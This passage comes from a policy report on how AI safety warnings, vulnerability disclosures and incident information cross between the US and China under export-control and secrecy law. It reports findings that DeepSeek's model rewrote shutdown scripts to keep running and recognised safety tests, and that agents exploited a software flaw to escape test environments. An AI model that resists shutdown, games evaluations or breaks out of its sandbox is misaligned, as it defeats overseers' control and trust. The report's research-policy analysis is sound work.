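Another Western finding, reported by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, was "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. A year later Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) described their own experiments on the effect at Shanghai AI Laboratory in a new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They found that contaminating just 1–5% of the training data made a model dishonest on other subjects, and that reducing the share of bad data made models only slightly more honest.

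This warning is useful to developers because it gives them a reason to screen their data before training. The Shanghai report came a year after the first paper, although other Chinese groups may have tested the effect sooner.

Some findings cross much faster. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By February, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) was citing research on the safety of DeepSeek's models by Robust Intelligence, an American security firm. The team at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, then ran its own tests in Chinese.

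DeepSeek has since commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though it could not revise or veto the findings. Two of the tests, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, grew out of Western studies of models that blackmailed people or resisted being switched off. DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek now knows that its model has a fault that researchers first noticed in American models.

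The exact percentages need some caution, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised these two tests as tests. In June 2026 the laboratory Neo Research had reported the same awareness in an earlier version of V4 Pro and in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

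Publication may be part of the cause, because descriptions of a public test can end up in the text that developers use to train their next models. A published test therefore helps a rival find a flaw, but it may become less reliable each year it stays in use.

### How open weights let a rival check

Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, an American engineer who reads about the shutdown scripts can check whether the problem is real without DeepSeek's agreement. The engineer can download the model, run the same scenario hundreds of times on a private machine, look inside the model for what triggers the behaviour, and retrain it to see whether the fault disappears. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, lists this sort of independent checking among the main benefits of open release.

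A Chinese engineer who reads about a flaw in a closed American model can test the flaw only by sending the model requests over the internet, and can't examine the model's internal workings. The provider's filters may block those requests, as they blocked Hugging Face's attack log, and the provider may change or withdraw the model before the engineer has finished. If the provider hasn't released the model, the engineer can't test the flaw at all.

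Closed models still allow some checking. Liu and colleagues tested four from American companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But six of the eight Chinese models in their study were open, compared with one of the five American models. The laboratory chose the models, so this isn't a census, but it does reflect the fact that American engineers can examine China's leading models much more closely than Chinese engineers can examine America's.

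Tse and colleagues note that outsiders who have a model's open weights but not its data and code can't reproduce its training, so they may confirm a fault without learning its cause. The largest open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a university researcher's desktop has.

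Fixing an open model is harder than checking it. The provider of a closed model can repair it once for everyone. The maker of an open model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the fix works only where downstream developers adopt it. A warning about an open model therefore has to reach thousands of users in both blocs, not just one company.

China may not keep its most advanced models open. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to them, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But ten days later Xi publicly encouraged open-source AI. If Beijing imposed such limits, American engineers would lose their best way to check Chinese safety claims.

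### What publication misses

Companies choose what to publish and can easily leave out a near miss. DeepSeek reportedly finished evaluating its models' most serious risks in 2025 but did not release the results. Chang and Hsiao report this in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, citing unnamed sources quoted in the South China Morning Post, and attribute such secrecy partly to Beijing's caution. American companies also withhold information. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026, but the company did not publish a full account until August.

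Even a voluntary report can come late. If "0813" in the name of DeepSeek's model stands for 13 August, Concordia AI's assessment appeared 15 weeks after that version.

Companies sometimes withhold details for good reasons. OpenAI waited about three weeks after warning JFrog to name the flawed software publicly, which presumably gave JFrog time to fix the flaw before other attackers could use it. But a Chinese laboratory running the same software would have had no reason to check it during those weeks.

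Language also slows the flow of information. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, published a report on AI safety and security in November 2025. The newsletter ChinAI published an English translation in 2026, with *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. AI can now translate such a report in minutes, so the harder part is knowing that it exists and is worth reading.

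An American reader would also have to sort through results that have little to do with dangerous behaviour. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes that the safety tests of China's internet regulator largely check whether a model follows the Communist Party's definition of safety. A high score could mean only that the model avoids banned political subjects.

Some Chinese warnings would be directly useful abroad. In March 2026 China's national cybersecurity response team warned the public about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the warning covered malicious plugins, hidden instructions on web pages and the agent's misreading of what users want. A coding agent that misreads a request could delete a customer's files. A topic about a Ministry of State Security guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", then drew more than a million views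 on a Chinese social network. An American developer who did not follow Chinese news could easily have missed both the warning and the guide.

Public incident databases should catch what individual readers miss, but their totals depend heavily on how they count. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's automated monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index.

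These totals don't separate English sources from Chinese ones, so they can't show how many Chinese incidents are missing. The number is probably large, because an English-speaking editor is less likely to notice an incident that appears only in a local Chinese newspaper. Automation may help, but it introduces errors. In the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks*, the software misspells the American Treasury secretary's name as "Scott Bisent", which looks like a translation error.

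### Conference rules, travel and joint work

Researchers also learn from one another at conferences, where a paper's author may mention an unpublished failed experiment. NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI conferences, put some of that contact at risk on 23 March 2026, when its organisers published a handbook that mistakenly linked to a broad American sanctions database. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the link implied a ban on dozens of Chinese organisations and their collaborators. The organisations included Huawei, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

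The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding researchers' attendance and accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reports. NeurIPS (2026) then apologised, explaining that the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and corrected the policy. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so Chinese researchers who cannot or would rather not travel to the United States can attend elsewhere. The correction removed the ban but did not resolve the wider worries about travel that Xiao describes.

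Joint work on safety has continued elsewhere. Concordia AI and the American research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai in July 2026. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations worked on the report, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a summary from a research centre at Fudan that came out in the same month. Tse and colleagues cite the report repeatedly in their guide for developers of open-weight models, so its findings can reach Chinese companies such as Z.ai.

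## What do export controls and secrecy laws forbid?

No American or Chinese law specifically bans a laboratory from warning a foreign competitor about a dangerous AI failure. But both countries control some of the technical detail that a useful warning would contain, and both give their officials a lot of discretion. A laboratory can almost always legally share a published paper abroad. Whether it needs a licence to describe the same failure in a private email depends on what the email contains and who receives it, and may be hard to judge.

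### When information counts as an American export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also have military ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. "Technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce, use or repair a product. Sending it abroad is an export, and so is describing it in a conversation abroad. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the regulations treat this as an export to China.

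Most technology can go to China without a licence, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one only for listed types of technology, certain dangerous uses and certain recipients. A short warning may contain no technology. For example, telling a competitor that coding agents sometimes delete files when asked to tidy a folder does not help it build a coding agent.

The EAR does not apply to published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), information counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a website, and pass it on without restriction. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a laboratory intends to publish and first sends to foreign co-authors, a journal's reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research. American engineers who intended to publish a paper about a failure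 could therefore send the draft to such researchers at a Chinese university months before publication.

Export controls have a separate exclusion for fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a researcher could send a copy of their doctoral thesis abroad freely if the research was fundamental, but otherwise needed a licence or an exception. A company's internal safety testing will often not qualify, because the company decides only afterwards whether outsiders may see the results.

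### Attack details and the carve-out for defenders

A log of an AI agent's break-in is more sensitive than a description of a deleted folder, because it may contain technology for "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed controls on intrusion software in 2015, and security researchers objected that they might need a licence just to report a flaw. BIS then sought narrower wording through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, not including China, that coordinates export controls (DLA Piper, 2021). BIS adopted the resulting wording in 2021. Its rule excludes technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the control on developing intrusion software.

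HSF Kramer (2021) quotes narrow definitions of "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The first means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The second means giving the people responsible for the repair the information they need about a cybersecurity incident. A rival laboratory fits these definitions better as a recipient if its own product has the same flaw than if it only uses the faulty software and has to wait for the maker to fix it.

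An account of a model resorting to blackmail in a test would contain no attack technology, so it would not need the carve-out for security flaws and cyber incidents. This makes it less important that the carve-out doesn't cover such behavior, which involves no security flaw in the usual sense and no cyber incident.

A licence exception, *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets American companies send cybersecurity tools and software to private companies in China for disclosure or incident response, but not to a "government end user". That category includes government-operated research institutions and telecoms companies in which a state holds at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. China Unicom, the state-owned company that tested DeepSeek's models in Chinese, would fall into this category, and Shanghai AI Laboratory might too.

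Unlike the licence exception, the exclusion for intrusion technology applies whether or not the recipient is a government body (Law360, 2022). An American company could therefore explain an attack method to a Chinese state laboratory to help the laboratory fix a flaw, but would need a licence to send it a controlled program that carries out the attack. The licence exception also does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without permission. China's rules on reporting software flaws to the government make such use harder for an American lawyer to rule out.

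### The Entity List and classified information

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a security or foreign policy risk. Sending them anything subject to the EAR usually requires a licence, even technology that an unlisted Chinese company could receive without one. The usual licence exceptions do not apply. BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025.

Suppose Hugging Face had found a dangerous fault in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 while using it to study the July attack. It could have published the details without a licence, but it might have needed one to send them privately to Z.ai, the only company able to correct the original model. That would depend on whether a fault report counts as "technology" under export controls, which is debatable. Publishing is therefore legally safer, even when private disclosure would be safer for users.

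Classification mainly affects warnings that pass through the government. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's own test results therefore stay unclassified unless it did the work under a classified contract or a similar arrangement. Officials could, however, classify findings from the government's voluntary examinations of new models. An engineer who learned of a classified finding could not repeat it to a Chinese laboratory, and officials would have to clear it for release before sending it through the incident channel.

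### Model weights and the November rule on chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first American export control specifically for the weights of advanced AI models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the export control category for model weights no longer exists.

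Closed weights are still subject to the general rules, so an American company would need a licence to send them to a firm on the Entity List. But a warning would rarely need to include weights. A more worrying episode for safety teams began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and disabled both models worldwide. Access to Fable 5 had evidently returned by July, when Hugging Face tried to use it.

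The directive was hard to reconcile with earlier policy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had long not counted foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they neither downloaded it nor received controlled technology. A company that read only the published rules in May would not have expected the June directive. Its lawyers now have reason to be careful about any information on its most advanced models.

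The November rule mainly concerns computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips, and for their associated software and technology, if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule doesn't cover a report on why an agent deleted files, because the report contains no chip technology.

The rule could in principle stop a Chinese laboratory from renting the computers needed to repeat an American test, but the threshold is high enough to make that unlikely. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Holding the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take at least 18 H100s.

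### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the proposal will give Chinese AI companies expanding overseas clearer restrictions.

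Two of the entries would directly affect warnings. According to the commerce ministry's spokesperson, China would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. If a Chinese laboratory's agent learned to write new malware, it would be important to tell American developers, but exporting a detailed explanation might be illegal.

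The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through papers or open-source releases. The spokesperson also promised near-automatic licences for several kinds of restricted export, including open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Foreigners' use of a restricted Chinese model over the internet would not count as an export, so an American engineer could still test the model that way. An American and a Chinese laboratory that agreed to study a failure together might qualify for the joint-research licence, though not for technology on the banned list.

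Public comment closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if a foreign owner takes control of the technology, or if the ministry specifically tells them to. On the form, they give the recipient, the country, the technology's use and its expected price. An engineer who emails someone about a failure isn't selling or licensing anything, so on a plain reading the email needs no registration.

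### Secrets, data and espionage in Chinese law

China's secrecy laws are harder to apply than its export rules because their main terms are broad. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that affect national security and interests once the authorities designate them secret. A private company's ordinary software fault would not normally qualify as a state secret.

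The revision also gave statutory protection to "work secrets". These are matters that state bodies and other organisations create or obtain in their work, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. If a company reports a failed AI system to the internet regulator, the regulator's copy of the report could easily become a work secret. It is less clear whether the company's own copy would too, particularly if the company is state-owned or was doing government work. The protection could therefore prevent a warning from being shared even after the company has reported the failure as Beijing requires.

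Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. The article does not cover sharing with foreign companies, so a Chinese company that found an OpenAI AI agent in its servers could send the logs to OpenAI more easily than to the FBI. The same law restricts exports of "important data", which generally have to pass a security assessment first. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important under this rule unless a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

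The 2023 revision of China's Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include illegally obtaining or providing other documents and data "related to national security and interests" for foreigners. Chinese officials have repeatedly described frontier AI as a matter of national security, so a researcher in Beijing would understandably hesitate over a message that might be lawful. An American company with staff in China would have a similar worry about asking for more details.

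Informal instructions can have as much effect as statutes. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. That advice does not ban emails about AI failures, but it probably discourages researchers from sending them.

### One failure and three emails

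Suppose a laboratory's coding agent uses a security flaw to get past a permission check and deletes a customer's files. An engineer wants to send a laboratory in the rival bloc (a) a paper, already online, about the failure, (b) an unpublished description of it, or (c) the prompts and logs needed to reproduce it.

| Material | American laboratory to a Chinese one | Chinese laboratory to an American one |
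|---|---|---|
| (a) Published paper | **Allowed**, even to a company on the Entity List | **Allowed** under the export rules, existing and proposed |
| (b) Unpublished description | **Allowed** to most companies if it contains no controlled technology. **Licence** for a company on the Entity List if the description counts as technology. **Unclear** where a general description becomes technology. | **Allowed**, most probably, for a private company's ordinary fault. **Licence** for restricted techniques under the draft list, and no export of banned ones. **Unclear** if the work involved the state. |
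| (c) Prompts and logs | **Allowed** to a private developer that will fix the same flaw. **Licence** for a company on the Entity List, and for controlled attack software going to a state institute. **Unclear** if the recipient is not responsible for a repair. | **Allowed** if the logs hold no secret, important or listed material. **Approval** for important data, and a **licence** for restricted techniques under the draft. **Unclear** what counts as related to national security. |

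The answers for (b) depend mostly on how much the engineer explains. An engineer in San Francisco can safely tell an ordinary Chinese company, "Our agent found a way round its permission check." A page on how to build the attack would have to qualify for the carve-out for defenders, unless the engineer really intends to publish it. In that case, sending it as a draft to qualifying researchers would take it outside the EAR, which may be easier than working out whether it fits the carve-out.

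The logs in (c) would help the recipient most, but they are the hardest to clear because a log can contain several kinds of sensitive material. Hugging Face's log was full of real attack commands. Others might contain customers' personal data, which both countries protect under separate rules, or show a model explaining how to produce a dangerous pathogen, which could be controlled technology for a different reason. A person or an AI model has to read each log before it can be shared. Writing a clean test that triggers the same failure on an invented customer's files would be a good compromise. That removes the personal data and perhaps the attack code, but it takes time and may lose the detail that caused the failure.

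### What lawyers advise and what a safe harbour would change

Much of what an American engineer might want to send is legal, but a company's lawyers may still advise against sending it. A wilful breach of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and BIS can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake. The company gains little by helping a rival, so a lawyer who is 90% sure that an email is legal may reasonably recommend not sending it.

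A year after the government said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Pillsbury (2026) was still suggesting that exporters check their deals against it. Congress's audit office had just concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the agency had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Pillsbury took the AI Diffusion Rule to be still legally in force and warned that the government has five years to bring a case. This cautious advice was sound, but it meant following a rule that the responsible agency had disowned. NeurIPS's short-lived ban in March went further than the law required.

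A safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions, would help most with these doubtful cases. The 2021 carve-out is a workable model. An AI version could cover descriptions of dangerous failures, the prompts that trigger them and logs with personal data removed, provided the purpose is to prevent the same failure elsewhere. To be useful, it would have to include state laboratories and companies on the Entity List. BIS set a precedent in 2020 when it let American companies share some technology with Huawei, which was on the list, so that they could keep working together on technical standards.

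The best argument against a safe harbour is that companies could pass on valuable know-how and call it safety information. A competitor could learn from a long log how a frontier agent plans and uses its tools, and could train its own model on the log. Excluding weights, working attack code and weapons information would reduce that risk, and so would requiring companies to send BIS a copy of each message. Requiring BIS's approval in advance would bring back the delay that the safe harbour is supposed to remove.

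An American safe harbour would protect only information leaving the United States. China would have to issue its own, and the more useful part of it would be a plain statement that reporting an AI failure to a foreign developer is neither espionage nor a leak of work secrets. The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson has said that China wants to work with other countries against the risk of losing control of AI, but a Chinese engineer can't rely on that statement as a legal defence.

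## Why does cyber incident information rarely cross US–China lines?

Software security has a familiar way for an engineer in one country to warn a company in another about a dangerous fault, which AI still lacks. China's rules even allow such warnings to go to American companies. But spies can use the same flaws that defenders need to fix, so both countries have gradually limited who hears about them early. Each country now often learns of cyber incidents in the other through public accusations.

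### How disclosure is meant to work

Someone who finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the maker, whatever country the maker is in, and the maker later publishes a fix, or patch, with a description of the flaw. Until the maker has had a chance to fix it, the flaw is a "zero-day", and everyone who runs the software is exposed. The wait can be short. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites a figure from the American security firm Mandiant of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019.

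Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws in its software before making them public, so that their products can block attacks sooner. Response teams, the specialists who handle attacks for a country or a company, also warn one another, many of them through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

Reporting flaws across borders can work even if the governments don't trust each other, as long as the finder believes the maker will fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. That is harder to believe if a government gets a copy of the report.

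### What China's 2021 rules require

In July 2021 China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry jointly issued rules on security flaws in "network products", meaning both hardware and software. They took effect that September, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list them as part of Chinese law. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out the duties of a company that learns of a flaw in its own product:

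1. It checks the flaw immediately, judges how serious it is and starts on a fix.
2. Within two days it reports the flaw to the industry ministry's online platform.
3. It tells the supplier if the flaw is in a component from another company, and tells customers how to protect themselves.

The industry ministry then shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team.

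Under the rules, researchers and others who look for flaws also may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they go through the maker and the ministries. They may not release tools for exploiting it or give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, took a mild view of that last restriction, which he read as blocking the trade in cyber weapons while leaving researchers free to report flaws to a foreign maker. The two-day deadline worried people more. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, called it "the most troubling part of the law". Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, feared that other governments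 would copy it. Each would then hold a store of unpatched flaws that its rivals would want to steal.

Suppose a Beijing laboratory's agent escapes its test environment through a flaw in an American company's software, much as OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's. The laboratory could legally tell the software's maker. But if China's rules on flaws in network products count the laboratory as an organisation that looks for flaws, it could not tell an American AI laboratory running the same software until the flaw was public. Export and secrecy law would also apply. A finding that a model resorts to blackmail is probably not a flaw in a network product, so these rules would not stop the laboratory from sharing a warning about it.

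### Where the reports go

China has three main government databases of flaws, with confusingly similar names.

| Database | Who runs it | Where its flaws come from | Who else can receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB | Industry ministry | Makers, under the two-day rule, and other reporters | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC |
| CNVD | CNCERT/CC | Volunteers, partner databases and the industry ministry | Security companies and other partners |
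| CNNVD | Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency | Partner security companies, and public sources | Not public |

Cary and Del Rosso traced how information about a flaw could get from the industry ministry to the intelligence ministry. CNCERT/CC's partners include both the Beijing office of the intelligence ministry's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor with a connection to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. These partnerships show that a route exists, but not that information about any particular flaw has passed through it.

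The same route may help Chinese defenders. A security company that sees a report early can update its products to detect attacks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso say this would be a significant advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm how many companies have early access.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free program that many other programs use to record their activity. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation in the United States maintain it. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. Chen told Apache on 24 November, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

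A timeline from the US health department puts the first known attack on 1 December and the first corrected version on 5 December. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a threat-intelligence partner for six months for not promptly telling it about the flaw.

It is unclear whether Alibaba broke a rule. Duan and Xie read the two-day reporting duty as binding only the software's maker, in this case Apache, with others only "encouraged" to report. Cary and Del Rosso think companies must also report flaws in products they use, but they base this partly on Alibaba's punishment. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, pointed out that telling the maker first is the industry norm.

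If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, officials would have known about the flaw by 26 November, five days before the first known attack and nine days before the fix. A government could have exploited the flaw during those nine days, which is why foreign companies worry about the rule even though it lets Chinese researchers contact them.

The penalty was mild and came four weeks after the warning had reached the right people. But Chinese companies learned from it that they can be expected to report to the ministry even when reporting is only "encouraged". The next engineer in Chen's position will probably still write to the foreign maker, but is likely to tell the ministry as well.

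### Do state hackers use the flaws?

In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence, compared how quickly the intelligence ministry's database and its American equivalent listed 17,940 flaws that appeared in both over the two years to September 2017. The Chinese database was usually quicker, taking 13 days on average against 33 for the American one. But it took more than four weeks to list 268 flaws that the American database had listed within six days. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with a third of flaws overall.

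The delay for one of the 268, a flaw in Microsoft Office, was 57 days, during which a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it. Microsoft had already published and patched the flaw, so the delay might have left some Chinese users uninformed, but it hid nothing from the rest of the world.

Another of the study's tests is weaker than it seems. It covered 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese state hackers. The American database was first to list 31 of them (97%), far above its usual share of about half. But it was also first to list 11 of 13 flaws (85%) exploited by malware linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). With samples this small, a gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in five. The American database may just be quick to list notorious flaws, whoever is using them. The Chinese database listed 30 of the 32 within six days.

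Recorded Future rechecked the 268 late entries in February 2018 and found that someone had backdated 267 of them, by 57 days on average, to make them look prompt (*China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*). The company treats this as a tacit admission that spies were evaluating the flaws. The backdating certainly shows that somebody wanted to hide the delays, but it could have been officials embarrassed by slow work.

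Cary and Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied the intelligence ministry's terms for its 151 partner companies. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 researchers to look for flaws and must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The minimums for all the partners total 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Nobody outside the ministry has counted how many flaws the companies submit. The partnership terms set these quotas separately from the two-day rule.

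The 2021 rules may have had a clearer effect on what China publishes. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT/CC's database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, such as those that run factories. In 2022 it listed ten. If the industry ministry had been telling manufacturers about new flaws, those flaws should have appeared in the database once patches came out. One foreign manufacturer's experience is consistent with the drop, though it is only a single case. The company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry, receiving none in return and hearing much less from researchers in China.

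Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days and said China's vulnerability-reporting rules were the likely reason. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that earlier fears had "likely been realised". But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and better detection or more ambitious hackers could also explain the increase.

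The most direct evidence comes from leaked files of i-Soon, a Chinese security company. Its employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, goes further and states that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

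There is good reason to think that Chinese security agencies obtain details of software flaws from researchers, but the evidence that the 2021 rules made the problem much worse is thin. A Western company deciding whether to send details to China may not care how much the rules contributed.

### How the United States and its companies cut contact

American restrictions had begun to interrupt these exchanges two years before China's rules. In September 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei after lawyers advised it on new US export rules. Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* quotes FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, who regretted the effect of such rules on incident responders. TechNode (2019) noted that the suspension could put Huawei's many users at risk, because FIRST's members share threat intelligence. It also listed Alibaba as a member, so FIRST had not excluded Chinese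 companies in general.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2022. Kaspersky (2022) replied that the decision called the principle of trust into question and hurt the whole profession. A response team is most likely to lose its membership when relations between governments are bad, which is also when it has the most to gain from such a forum.

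The losses affected both sides. An earlier Atlantic Council study, which Cary and Del Rosso summarise, found that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer flaws after Washington put them on the Entity List. Some of the missing reports would have helped protect users of Western software.

Microsoft broke with Chinese partners after attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a contest in May 2025. Microsoft notified its early-warning partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attackers were using the flaw by 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The first patch was incomplete. The attackers compromised dozens of government agencies and companies, FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access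 to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports, and one group later deployed ransomware.

Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details of the flaw. The timing is suspicious, though someone could have found the flaw independently. In July, Microsoft limited early warnings about flaws for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central reports that about a dozen Chinese companies were in the early-warning programme. They now receive a general written description when the patch comes out, without sample attack code.

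The two-day reporting duty may not strictly apply to a Chinese security company that hears about a Microsoft flaw, because the company didn't make the product. After Log4Shell, however, Microsoft could hardly count on such a company to keep the flaw from the ministry.

Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion, since American intelligence agencies also keep some zero-days secret for their own use. Officials from several agencies first weigh a flaw's value to spies against the danger to the public. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses a later Atlantic Council study that urged Washington to strengthen its supply of such flaws if it wants to stay competitive. Unlike Chinese law, American law doesn't require companies to hand over every flaw they find, but that does little to reassure a Chinese engineer who wonders what an American agency would do with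 an early warning.

### What became of the 2015 agreement

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried to reduce this suspicion in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and that each would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They also created a high-level dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for urgent problems.

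The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and the two governments announced that they had launched the hotline. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. In late 2018 American officials publicly accused China of breaking the promise about trade secrets, and prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's intelligence ministry.

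Chinese hacking of American companies fell around the time of the two presidents' agreement. But the security firm FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it.

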